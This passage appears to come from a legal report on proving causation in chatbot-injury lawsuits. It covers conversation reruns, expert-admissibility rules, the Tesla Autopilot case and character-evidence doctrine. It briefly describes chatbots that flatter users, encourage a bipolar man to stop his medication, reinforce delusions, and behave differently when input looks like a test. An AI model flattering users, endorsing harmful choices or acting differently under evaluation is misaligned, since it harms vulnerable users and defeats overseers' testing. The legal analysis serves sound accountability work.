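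A lawyer could use these figures to show that OpenAI knows how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but the figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some of the 1.2 million may have become suicidal partly because of ChatGPT, and others may have opened it because they were already suicidal and wanted help. To calculate an RR, an epidemiologist would also need to know how often similar people become suicidal without ChatGPT or with a safer version of it.

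### Rerunning the conversation

The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains that most epidemiology is observational because of ethical limits on experiments with people. But an expert can, without endangering anyone, give an AI model the same conversation hundreds of times, then change one feature and do it all again.

Consider the reply that encouraged the man with bipolar disorder to stop taking his medicine. If the developer still has the version he used, an expert could test it like this:

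1. Restore the model with its hidden instructions, its filters and the settings that control how randomly it chooses words.
2. Restore what the system had stored about him, along with the conversation up to his last message before the reply.
3. Generate 200 replies to that message.
4. Change only the feature that the family calls defective, and generate another 200.
5. Have clinicians grade all 400 replies without knowing which version wrote them.

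A rerun that leaves out the stored memories could produce a different result. After withdrawing an update that made ChatGPT flatter users in 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases.

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* is a precedent for this grading method. Clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers to psychotic and ordinary messages without knowing which of three versions had produced them. According to a summary by JAMA Network, all three often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers to the psychotic messages. GPT-5 did better than the free product, but the confidence intervals for the three versions overlapped. Unlike a rerun of one man's conversation, the study measured ChatGPT's answers to a set of test messages.

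The rerun will not reproduce the original reply word for word, and it doesn't have to. Even software set to choose the most likely word every time can give different answers, because rounding varies slightly with how many other requests the computer is handling. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab reports asking an open model the same question 1,000 times at that setting and getting 80 different answers. After he rewrote parts of the software, all 1,000 answers were identical. The expert in the medicine case should use the same settings as the man's chatbot, including its randomness, because the aim is to learn how often it would have given a harmful reply.

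### What 38 against 6 would prove

Suppose the clinicians judge 38 of the original version's 200 replies harmful (19%) and 6 of the changed version's 200 (3%). If the change made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance in fewer than one in a million such experiments.

The original version's rate of harmful replies is 6.3 times the changed version's, so the formula gives a probability of causation of 84%. This figure is cautious, because the change would have prevented 32 of the 38 harmful replies (84%) even if the changed version had failed only when the original also failed. With only 200 replies from each version, the true ratio could plausibly be as low as 2.7, but the probability would still be 63%. The family would therefore have good evidence for the first connection in its case, between the developer's decision and the chatbot's reply.

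The chat log already shows that this man received a harmful reply, so it wouldn't help the developer much on causation to object that such replies are rare even in the original version, at about one in five.

Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, warn that experts may struggle to prove causation even when a developer hands over its documents, training data and logs, partly because it is hard to follow how an AI system turns an input into an output. A rerun avoids some of that difficulty because the expert needs to see only the inputs and outputs. But the expert still has to choose the right comparison. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, propose testing whether a decision would have been different if the organization had not used an algorithm at all. That makes sense for a bank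 that replaced its loan officers with software, but in a suit over a defective chatbot the comparison should be with a properly designed one.

An expert can easily change a hidden instruction or a filter. If the family blames the model's training, the change is much harder because retraining a large model is extremely expensive. A cheaper method is to compare copies of the model that the developer saved before and after the disputed stage of training. Developers already do similar work. OpenAI traced the 2025 flattery partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the signal that limited flattery. A plaintiff harmed by that update could offer this explanation as evidence against OpenAI because it is the company's own statement.

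Researchers have also tried to trace outputs to individual training documents. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) estimated which documents had most affected particular answers from models with up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The method gives approximations, and a family that sues seldom needs that much detail. The family has to identify a decision that a careful developer would have made differently, and a list of influential documents may not reveal such a decision.

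A newer model is a poor comparison, even setting aside the separate rules on using later fixes as evidence. Developers change many things between models, so a better result from the new one would not show which change was responsible.

Experts can also mislead themselves by testing too many features. If an expert tests 20 harmless features and accepts any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look defective. The usual protection is to decide in advance what to test. OpenAI and MIT registered their questions before their experiment began, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). An expert planning a rerun could write down the suspected flaw, the number of replies to generate and the definition of "harmful", and then report every run. This would also help defend the results if the other side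 asks the judge to exclude them.

### Long conversations

Heavy users receive hundreds of replies, so even a 3% failure rate is likely to expose them to a harmful one. If each reply independently has a 3% chance of being harmful, the chance that 50 replies are all harmless is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. A user who receives 50 replies therefore has about a 78% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply.

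The plaintiff can use this number to argue that the developer should have expected heavy users to receive harmful replies. The developer can argue that even the improved chatbot would probably have given the man at least one, so the improvement might not have saved him. At 19% per reply, the original version was almost certain to produce a harmful reply within 50. Dividing roughly 100% by 78% gives a ratio of about 1.28, which means a probability of causation of only 22%. The family could answer that the amount of encouragement matters, because the original would produce an average of nine or ten harmful replies in 50, and the improved version one or two.

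In practice, the replies in a conversation are not independent, because the model reads its earlier replies before writing the next. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (April 2026), some users drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. If harmful replies cluster, fewer users receive any. In the extreme case, 3% of conversations would contain only harmful replies and the rest would contain none, so a user's chance of receiving one would be 3% rather than 78%.

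An expert should therefore try to rerun whole conversations as well as single replies. This is difficult because the man wrote each message in response to what the chatbot had just told him. If the improved version had answered his tenth message differently, he would probably have written a different eleventh. The expert could have another AI model write his messages, but these would only be guesses about what he would have written.

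### How the person would have responded

For the same reason, a rerun cannot show whether a better reply would have kept the man on his medicine. He might have called his doctor, or ignored the advice and thrown the pills away.

This uncertainty can decide the case. Suppose the jurors accept an 84% chance that the flaw produced the harmful reply, but think there is only a 55% chance that a safe reply would have kept him on his medicine. Multiplying the two gives 46%, so the family would lose even if nobody disputed that stopping the medicine led to the crash.

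The chat log may contain better evidence of how he would have responded. If he had twice put off quitting after the chatbot suggested talking to his doctor, jurors could reasonably infer that he would have listened a third time. If he had ignored that advice many times, they could infer the opposite. His relatives can describe how he usually made treatment decisions, and a psychiatrist can explain how mania affects judgment.

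A psychiatrist does not have to conclude that the chatbot was the main cause. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report from June 2026, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors that had affected their patient's behavior, engagement with treatment and decline, but not the primary cause of his psychosis. In California, similar testimony about a plaintiff could help to show that the chatbot was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

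## Who may testify as an expert on an AI system

Clinicians who grade a chatbot's replies, or a psychiatrist who thinks those replies worsened a man's mania, can give jurors those opinions only as expert witnesses. Unlike an ordinary witness, who describes what she saw or heard, an expert may draw conclusions about events she never witnessed. The judge therefore has to check first how she reached them, a duty lawyers call gatekeeping.

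### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Federal Rule 702 lets a witness qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, so a programmer without a degree may qualify. The party calling her must then show that, more likely than not:

1. her specialized knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
2. her testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
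3. her testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
4. her opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

An amendment added the phrase "more likely than not" to the rule in December 2023. Judges were already supposed to apply that standard, but many had left it to jurors to decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied her method properly. The advisory committee called those rulings incorrect in its note to the amendment. The amendment also reworded the fourth requirement to stop experts from claiming more than their methods can support.

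To judge reliability, courts start with four factors, none of which is decisive on its own. They come from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court's ruling in the morning-sickness drug case that later produced the doubled-risk test. The judge considers whether the expert's theory can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether other specialists generally accept it.

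The Supreme Court also required testimony to "fit" the dispute. For example, an astronomer's knowledge of the phases of the moon can help prove that a certain night was dark, but not that a man behaved irrationally that night, unless there is good evidence that the moon affects behavior.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the court extended gatekeeping to engineers and other experts who rely on experience. A tire specialist had looked for four signs that a driver had misused a burst tire, and his rule was to call the tire defective if he found fewer than two. The court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony, partly because nothing showed that other specialists used this rule.

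### California's Sargon test

The state judge handling the coordinated ChatGPT cases applies a different test, from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). In that case, a small maker of dental implants claimed that the university's botched clinical trial had kept the company from becoming a market leader. Its expert estimated the lost profits at $220 million to about $1.2 billion, although the company had earned about $101,000 in 1998. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the estimate.

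Under *Sargon*, a judge must exclude an expert's opinion if it rests on material that experts can't reasonably rely on, if the material the expert used doesn't support the expert's reasons, or if the opinion is speculative. The judge may not exclude an expert merely because another expert's view seems more persuasive.

In California, a party offering results from a new scientific technique must also show that scientists in the field generally accept the technique (*People v. Kelly*, 1976). A psychiatrist's ordinary clinical opinion usually doesn't have to meet this requirement, but testimony based on a new way of reading a model's internal workings might have to.

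### The crash in Benavides v. Tesla

The most detailed rulings so far on experts in an AI injury case concern a Tesla Model S. Its owner, George McGee, was driving home from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida, on the night of April 25, 2019. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone trying to book a flight when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it.

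Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was going 62. He ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries. The car's data showed that it had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The car did not brake or give an audible warning of any of them.

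Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla separately, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida combined their cases. The plaintiffs relied on expert testimony from Mary "Missy" Cummings, who specializes in autonomous systems and AI safety, and Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who reconstructs crashes. Tesla accepted their qualifications but asked Judge Beth Bloom to exclude their opinions as speculation. She ruled on the request in June 2025 in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*.

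### What Cummings could tell the jury

Cummings offered four opinions, and Bloom allowed all of them.

Cummings first argued that Tesla should not have let drivers turn on Autopilot outside its operating limits. Tesla's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but the software also let drivers use it on two-lane roads like the one McGee was driving on. She noted that Tesla's expert had admitted the company could have enforced the limits. She also cited a recommendation by federal crash investigators and the practice of other carmakers.

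Tesla replied that only General Motors had such a restriction in 2019, and that GM's system needed stricter safeguards because it was hands-off. Tesla also pointed out that no industry standard required the restriction. Bloom answered that a design can meet industry standards and still be defective. When Tesla made the same argument about hands-off systems against Moore, Bloom left it to the jury.

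Cummings's second opinion was that a camera watching the driver's face would monitor his attention better than the car's method, which measured the force of his hands on the wheel. She cited investigators who had called wheel force a "poor surrogate" for attention. Tesla objected that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel in the 20 seconds before the crash, so a faster hands-off alert would have made no difference. Bloom thought this supported Cummings, because McGee had his hands on the wheel and still wasn't watching the road.

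Third, Cummings said the car was defective because it detected obstacles without warning McGee or braking. She could not explain how Tesla should have redesigned the software, but she didn't have to, because Florida, like California, has a test for defects based on what ordinary consumers expect.

Her last opinion was that Tesla's warnings and training were inadequate. She had no scientific study to support this, but she had other evidence. McGee had received no training, Tesla's experts acknowledged that drivers learned mainly by trial and error, and nearly 7% of respondents to the company's own survey thought "Autopilot" meant that the car could drive itself. But Bloom barred her from repeating some deposition remarks that the judge found inflammatory and unhelpful.

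### Where Moore went too far

Moore also said that Tesla's training was inadequate, but Bloom excluded this opinion because Moore hadn't explained what drivers failed to learn, what Tesla should have taught them or how that would have reduced the risk. Cummings reached almost the same conclusion but gave enough reasons for it.

Bloom also excluded Moore's opinion that using "beta" software in a car was dangerous. Moore had not explained what "beta" meant in the car industry or why such software carried more risk, and had said that the opinion "speaks for itself". An expert on chatbots could make the same mistake by telling jurors that a company "rushed" a model or that the model was "misaligned", without connecting either word to a particular test or failure.

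The admissibility of Moore's opinion on driver monitoring was harder to decide. When a driver ignored several warnings, Autopilot switched off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had learned to get around this by parking for a moment and setting off again. He had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. Moore said that a week-long lockout after each strikeout would have prevented the crash, because either Autopilot would have been off that night or McGee would have driven more carefully to avoid losing it.

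Tesla pointed out that longer lockouts would have changed the timing of later strikeouts and lockouts. If each strikeout had locked McGee out for a week, for example, he could not have collected 23 in three months, so nobody can be sure that a lockout would have been in effect on April 25. Bloom called this argument persuasive but admitted the opinion anyway, because an expert with a reliable method doesn't need to be certain.

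Moore also cited an "empirical study" that consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Judge Bloom agreed with Tesla that this was hardly a study, but let Moore rely on the conversations as part of his experience. A stricter judge could have excluded them. Moore had better support in the car's logs, which showed how often McGee used Autopilot and how quickly he restarted it.

### Tesla's tests of other cars

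Courts screen defendants' expert testimony too. Tesla wanted to show that no 2019 car could have avoided this crash, so its expert, Ryan Harrington, tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo. A party that recreates an accident must show that the test conditions were substantially similar to those of the accident.

Bloom excluded the first set of tests, in which the cars approached the back of a target at 25 miles per hour in daylight. She admitted two other sets, in which the cars approached the side of a vehicle at about 60 miles per hour in the dark. None of the test cars had its driver-assistance system switched on, which the plaintiffs said made the comparison unfair. Bloom left that question to the jury because the parties disagreed about how much of Autopilot had still been working in McGee's car.

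A rerun of a chatbot conversation could face the same objection. If an expert leaves out the user's stored memories or tests one short message in place of a three-week conversation, the other side can argue that she tested a different situation. Bloom's ruling suggests that small differences affect only the weight of a test, while a difference in the condition in dispute can lead a court to exclude the test.

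### Why causation went to the jury

Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. McGee admitted that he would have seen the intersection if he had looked up, and both sides agreed that he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the collision in the last five seconds. Moore and Cummings conceded that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot.

Both sides agreed that Autopilot stayed at least partly engaged, because McGee had not pressed the accelerator down by more than 20%. They disagreed about whether pressing it had disabled emergency braking, so that question was for the jury.

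Two of the plaintiffs' theories also did not depend on the brakes. If Tesla had blocked Autopilot on that road, or had stopped McGee from restarting it so easily, he would have had to steer the car himself and would probably have been watching the road. The experts said Autopilot had made him complacent, and McGee supported them by testifying that he had thought of it as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

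Bloom held that this evidence could support a finding that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash. Florida law, like California's, did not require the defect to be the only cause, and the plaintiffs did not have to rule out every possibility that McGee would have crashed anyway.

### The verdict and the appeal

On August 1, 2025, the jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). The jurors found McGee mainly responsible. Singleton Schreiber's *Tesla Loses Crucial Autopilot Ruling That Could Cost Hundreds of Millions* reports that they found Tesla 33% responsible. The verdict against Tesla consisted of about $43 million for its share of the compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

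In a motion later that month, Tesla (2025) challenged the experts again, arguing that Moore and Cummings had given no reason beyond their own beliefs to think that a different design would have changed McGee's behavior. It also quoted the advisory committee's 2023 note on gatekeeping. This is a serious argument because Bloom had answered several of Tesla's objections by saying they affected the weight of the testimony.

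That answer is still permissible under the note, because once a judge finds that an expert has enough data and a reliable method, the remaining criticisms go to the jury. Cummings's opinion on operating limits seems safe from exclusion under that approach, since it rested on Tesla's manual, an admission by Tesla's expert and a competitor's practice. Moore's opinion on lockouts is more vulnerable.

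In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argue that the safeguards the experts wanted were not standard in 2019 and that some had disadvantages. For instance, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for nothing and be hit from behind. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing Tesla when the jury mainly blamed the driver. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

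If the appeals court decides that Bloom should have excluded both experts, it could end the case without a new trial. Under *Weisgram v. Marley* (2000), an appeals court may remove wrongly admitted testimony and rule for the defendant if the remaining evidence can't support the verdict.

### Four kinds of AI expertise

A suit over a chatbot would probably need several experts, because someone who understands the software can't usually diagnose the user. The Daubert factors affect each specialty differently.

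| Expertise | Testing | Error rate | General acceptance | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering design | Change one feature and compare results | Measurable for one feature, rarely for a whole design | Few agreed standards for chatbots | The flaw must bear on this user's conversation |
| Safety evaluation | Repeat the test on the same version | Measurable against human graders | Testing is routine, but methods vary | The test must resemble the actual use |
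| Interpretability | Change the model's internal activity and watch its output | Usually unknown for a new conversation | Researchers still disagree | The finding must help to prove a defect or its effect |
| Psychiatry | Hard to test for one patient | Unknown for most opinions about cause | Strong for diagnosis, weak for chatbots as a cause | The opinion must explain this person's illness or choice |

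An engineer can offer an opinion much like the one Cummings gave. She might say that a chatbot should end certain conversations, and cite a competitor's product that does so. Her opinion would be stronger if she had tested the change. Testing a change to a car requires a track and a robot driver, but an expert with access to a chatbot can run hundreds of comparisons cheaply. A judge could therefore reasonably ask why she had not tested it.

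Safety evaluators can measure their error rates, but a low rate can still mislead jurors. Suppose a program searches 10,000 chatbot replies for dangerous advice, 100 of which contain it. The program catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless replies, or 198. Only 95 of the 293 flagged replies (32%) are therefore dangerous. An expert who reported 293 dangerous replies would exaggerate the problem threefold, even though the program classified about 98% of all replies correctly. She should have people check a sample of the flagged replies and use the results to correct the total.

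An expert's test must also fit the facts of the case. A model that handles single test questions well may do worse in a long conversation, and some models behave differently when their input looks like a test.

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model. A researcher might testify that an internal pattern associated with suicide became active during a user's last conversation, and that the chatbot continued anyway. This testimony would resemble the evidence that McGee's car had detected the Tahoe. But Tesla's engineers had built the car to detect vehicles and record the result, while a researcher has to infer what a pattern inside a language model represents.

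She can test that inference by strengthening or suppressing the pattern and seeing whether the replies change as she predicted. But the method may work on some conversations and fail on others. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that their technique for tracing a model's calculations gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The same month, a Google DeepMind team reported disappointing results from a popular interpretability method and made it a lower priority. Techniques may have improved since then, but an expert would still need to show how often hers is right about conversations like this one.

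Under *Kelly*, a California judge might exclude such testimony until more researchers accept the technique. But the plaintiff may not need the testimony if the user typed that he planned to kill himself, because the chat log proves that the chatbot received the warning, and jurors can read the log without an expert's help.

### Ruling out other causes

Psychiatrists have well-established methods for diagnosing mania or depression, but it is harder to identify what caused an episode. Doctors often use differential etiology, in which they list the plausible causes of an illness and then rule out those that don't fit the patient. Each cause on the list must be capable of producing the illness, so the psychiatrist needs evidence of general causation before ruling anything out.

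In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, explained how carefully a doctor must rule out other causes. Peter Engilis blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his blood cancer. His expert, a cancer specialist, dismissed obesity as a cause because Engilis was not obese. When the medical records cast doubt on that, the doctor argued that obesity didn't cause this cancer anyway, but he did not adequately support that claim either. The court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony. It also said that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favor of admitting expert testimony.

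If the man with bipolar disorder who stopped taking his medicine had relapsed twice before he used a chatbot, a psychiatrist would have to explain why she thinks this relapse was different. She might point to messages showing that he had taken his pills for three years and stopped the day after the chatbot praised the idea of stopping. A federal judge in California would have good reason to exclude her testimony if she ignored his earlier relapses, but she would not have to show that his illness played no part.

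Bloom was more lenient, writing that Moore did not have to rebut every alternative. But the two rulings are compatible. Moore used data on how the driver, McGee, behaved with Autopilot to explain why Autopilot's design mattered despite McGee's carelessness. Engilis's doctor identified a competing cause but could not account for it.

The social media litigation raises the same problem on a larger scale, because teenagers become depressed for many reasons and most studies of social media are observational. In the California state cases, Judge Carolyn Kuhl applied *Sargon* in September 2025 and let most of the plaintiffs' causation experts testify. The trial that led to Kaley's verdict against Meta and YouTube followed a few months later. In the federal cases, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers must apply Rule 702 and follow *Engilis*, so she could exclude some of the testimony that Kuhl allowed.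 Families suing OpenAI face the same risk when they bring similar claims in both state and federal court.

### Does gatekeeping ask for science that does not exist?

Excluding an expert can end a case, because courts generally require expert testimony on questions beyond ordinary knowledge. Jurors know that drivers should watch the road, but not how driver-assistance software should monitor drivers. In *Wilson-Wolf v. Tesla*, a New York court ruled in January 2026 against a driver who had offered no expert.

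Plaintiffs' lawyers can fairly complain that strict gatekeeping favors developers of the newest products. Good studies take years, and a developer may replace a model within months. If courts always waited for peer-reviewed research, the first people hurt by a new system could never win, and companies would have less reason to study the harm. In *Turner v. Iowa Fire Equipment* (2000), a federal appeals court accepted that the "first several victims of a new toxic tort" should not lose merely because the medical literature was incomplete.

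Defendants can reply that jurors cannot test an expert's claim themselves and may believe whichever witness seems more confident or sympathetic. During the 1990s, juries awarded large sums to women who blamed silicone breast implants for diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Later research, including a review by a panel of scientists appointed by a federal judge, did not find that the implants caused those diseases. By then the manufacturer Dow Corning had filed for bankruptcy.

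The court in *Turner* excluded the plaintiff's doctor, despite its sympathy for early victims, because he had not seriously tried to rule out other causes. That is a sensible compromise, because a judge shouldn't demand studies that nobody has had time to do but can insist that an expert do the work that is already possible. Bloom took a similar approach in *Benavides*, where she admitted opinions that had no formal study behind them. The plaintiffs also asked her to let a manufacturing claim proceed because AI was new and complex, but she dismissed it because they had no evidence that McGee's Autopilot differed from the intended design.

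The objection that the science doesn't exist yet is weaker for claims about a model than for claims about its users. Within a few weeks, an expert with access to the right version can rerun a conversation, measure how often her graders disagree about the responses, and publish her method for others to criticize. A psychiatrist can't repeat a patient's experience as a test, and it may take years to learn how often chatbots set off psychosis. Judges should therefore be stricter with an engineer who has skipped an easy test than with a psychiatrist who admits what her field doesn't yet know. If the psychiatrist testifies that the chatbot probably caused the illness, she still needs evidence of both general and specific causation.

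A judge who can't choose between two experts' methods can appoint the court's own expert under Federal Rule 706 or section 730 of the California Evidence Code, though judges seldom do. In a chatbot case, that expert could supervise a rerun under conditions that both sides had agreed on in advance. Jurors might give a court's expert too much credit, but they would at least have one set of results that neither side had paid for alone.

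## When a model's or a company's past behavior can be used

Jurors who hear that a chatbot encouraged five other users to stop taking their medicine will find it easier to believe that it encouraged a sixth to do so. They may also decide that its developer deserves to pay, regardless of what happened to the sixth. The law limits such evidence with a rule about the character of people and a separate test for accidents involving products. Because a chatbot is software that converses like a person, lawyers can argue about whether the rule or the test applies.

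### The ban on character evidence

Under Federal Rule 404, a party may not use a person's character to prove that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. A cyclist who says that a driver ran a red light cannot prove it by showing that the driver is reckless, or by listing the driver's three earlier crashes so that jurors will conclude that he is. Section 1101 of the California Evidence Code is similar, and Section 1104 adds that a person's general carefulness or carelessness cannot be used to prove how well he did something on one occasion.

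Character evidence is often relevant, but the Supreme Court explained in *Michelson v. United States* (1948) that judges exclude it because it tends to "weigh too much with the jury". Jurors may overestimate how consistently people behave, or punish a driver for past crashes whether or not he caused the one at issue.

A past act is still admissible if it proves something other than character. Rule 404's examples include motive, plan, knowledge and absence of mistake. If the driver's brakes had failed the week before, that incident helps prove he knew about the problem, regardless of what sort of driver he is. George Joseph Smith's defense at his 1915 murder trial in England was that his wife had drowned in her bath by accident. Jurors heard that two women he married later had also drowned in their baths. They could see that three such accidents were unlikely without judging Smith's character.

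### Habit and routine practice

Rule 406 and section 1105 of California's code admit evidence of a person's habit, or an organization's routine practice, to prove that the person or organization did the same thing on a particular occasion. A habit is a regular response to a specific, recurring situation. For example, a driver who stops at the crossing by his house every morning has a habit, which is more specific than a character trait such as being careful.

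A developer's routine practice can be evidence of what it did when its records are incomplete. Suppose its staff ran the same self-harm test before 11 releases of a chatbot, and the record for the twelfth is missing. The developer could use the 11 tests as evidence that it also tested the twelfth release. If the staff had skipped the test before all 11, the plaintiff could argue that they skipped it again. If they had run it before six and skipped it before five, neither side could show a routine.

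### Does a model have a character?

The wording of the rules suggests that the character ban does not cover an AI model. Rule 404 and section 1101 both apply to a "person". Section 175 of the California code defines "person" to include companies and public bodies as well as human beings, but does not mention software.

Courts have also long accepted past events as evidence of what a thing is like. *Survival of the Fittest?*, a 2011 law review article by Kidd, Viano and Stephenson, traces the practice to *Darling v. Town of Westmoreland* (1872). A horse had backed off a bridge and injured its rider, who said a pile of lumber near the road had frightened it. The defense blamed the horse's bad temper. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have let another rider testify that the same lumber had frightened his horse, because that horse's fright, like the first horse's,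 was evidence of the lumber's "dangerous character".

A developer could reply that the reasons for the ban apply to chatbots too. Jurors who hear that a model "lied" during a test may get angry and assume it lies everywhere. Its behavior may also depend heavily on the situation, as people's does. In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested thousands of schoolchildren and found that a child who cheated in one situation was often honest in another. A model that deceives people in a contrived test might behave well in ordinary use.

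A model, unlike a driver, can be rerun to measure how often it does something in a given situation. In a claim over a chatbot's design, the chatbot's tendencies are part of what the plaintiff has to prove, because jurors can't judge how dangerous the design is without knowing how often it produces dangerous replies. Even for people, the law allows proof of character when character is an element of the claim. For example, someone who sues a car's owner for lending it to a reckless driver may prove that the driver was reckless.

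Whether the judge treats the model as a person or a product matters most when the log is missing. Suppose the family of the man with bipolar disorder has no record of what the chatbot told him, but their expert finds that the same version encouraged users to stop their medicine in 38 of 200 similar test conversations. If the judge treated the model as a person, the family could not use this result to prove what it did that night, because the result would show only a general tendency, and 19% is far too irregular to be a habit. If the judge treated it as a product, the jury could hear the result if the test conversations were similar enough to his.

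Courts should treat the model as a product. Extending Rule 404 to software would exclude some of the best evidence about it, and judges can already use Rule 403 to address the risk that evidence will anger jurors. For example, a judge could admit the 38 replies but bar the lawyers from calling the chatbot a liar.

### A company with a careless safety culture

In California, the ban covers companies because the code's definition of "person" includes them. A plaintiff cannot argue that a developer is generally careless about safety and was therefore careless with this model.

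The federal text is less clear about whether Rule 404's ban on character evidence protects companies. Rule 406 mentions organizations separately from persons, so a plaintiff could argue that the drafters left companies out of Rule 404 on purpose. But "person" in a federal statute normally includes companies, and federal courts have usually assumed that the ban protects them.

Plaintiffs can argue that a safety culture, unlike a personality, consists of budgets, staffing and rewards, which directly affect what employees do. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam that struck the wing. A developer would answer that arguments about culture let jurors avoid deciding what happened with the product at issue. For example, a company that rushed out an image generator may have tested its chatbot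 thoroughly.

Both arguments have some merit, so a judge should ask the plaintiff to connect the company's culture to the disputed decision. An email in which a manager cancels the chatbot's own tests to meet a launch date is not character evidence, because it concerns the conduct the plaintiff is suing over. Bonuses for launching on time could show the manager's motive. The image generator's launch could show that the company knew what happens when it skips tests, if the two products had similar problems.

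The ban also restricts developers. A company cannot prove that it tested this model carefully by showing that it has published safety research for ten years.

Past conduct matters more when jurors consider punitive damages, because ignoring a danger repeatedly is worse than overlooking it once. But in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not punish a company for conduct unlike the conduct that harmed the plaintiff.

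### The test for other similar incidents

Lawyers call other accidents involving the same or a similar product "other similar incidents". In the federal courts of Florida, Georgia and Alabama, which follow the Eleventh Circuit, the party that wants to use such an incident must show three things:

1. The incident was substantially similar to the one in the case.
2. It was not too remote in time.
3. Its probative value outweighs any potential prejudice or confusion.

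The last requirement is stricter than Rule 403, which favors admission.

Courts use the test to keep out vague claims about a product's record. Rumberger's *Product Liability and Other Similar Incidents*, a law firm's guide for manufacturers, describes *Ford v. Hall-Edwards* (2007), in which a Florida appeals court ordered a new trial because jurors had heard about "hundreds" of deaths and injuries in other Ford Explorer rollovers, though no one had shown that those accidents were similar.

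It is harder to decide whether the incidents must have the same cause. In *Godfrey v. Precision Airmotive* (2010), the plaintiffs blamed a carburetor for carbon in an airplane's engine and wanted to use evidence of more than 100 other engine problems. A Florida appeals court excluded that evidence, partly because carbon builds up for many reasons. But in *Adams v. Toyota* (2017), a federal appeals court let other Camry drivers testify about sudden acceleration, although Toyota objected that nobody had traced their accidents to the same defect. The court found it enough that the cars had behaved alike. Each driver had taken a foot off the gas pedal, found the brakes ineffective and failed to regain control within 600 feet.

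Plaintiffs suing over chatbots will prefer *Adams*, because they can compare a chatbot's replies without knowing which calculations produced them. If they instead offer evidence of other users' suicides, developers can cite *Godfrey*, because suicide also has many causes.

How similar an earlier incident must be also depends on what it is supposed to prove. Suppose a customer slips on a wet step in a store, and a month later another trips on a loose carpet on the same stairs. The first fall is no evidence that the carpet was loose, but it does show that the owner had a reason to inspect the stairs. In *Laird v. T.W. Mather* (1958), the California Supreme Court relaxed the similarity requirement for earlier accidents used to prove notice, meaning that the defendant had been alerted to a danger. The earlier accident only has to be one that would have drawn the defendant's attention to the danger.

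Defendants may want to use a product's good record as evidence. In *Hogan v. Gable* (2010), a man had cut his hand on the metal mesh of a dunking booth, and the owner wanted to show that nobody had complained since 1990. A Florida appeals court rejected the evidence because someone had added the mesh between 2000 and 2002, and the trial judge had not considered whether the booth was still similar after that change. A developer that cites two years without complaints could face the same objection if it replaced the model during that time.

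But in *Tran v. Toyota* (2005), the Eleventh Circuit let Toyota use a study of many different accidents to show that its seat belts worked well in general. The similarity test did not apply because Toyota was not trying to reenact the plaintiff's accident. A developer could probably cite *Tran* to support using statistics on how its chatbot handles all conversations about self-harm.

### The other crashes in Benavides v. Tesla

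In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the Florida case over a driver who reached for his dropped phone while using Autopilot, the plaintiffs wanted jurors to hear about 232 other accidents. For each accident, Judge Beth Bloom told them to provide eight kinds of information, most of which have a counterpart for chatbots.

| What Bloom asked for | Counterpart for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Year and model of the car | Name and version of the model |
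| Date of the accident | Date of the conversation |
| Differences from the Autopilot in this car | Differences in training, hidden instructions, filters and stored memories |
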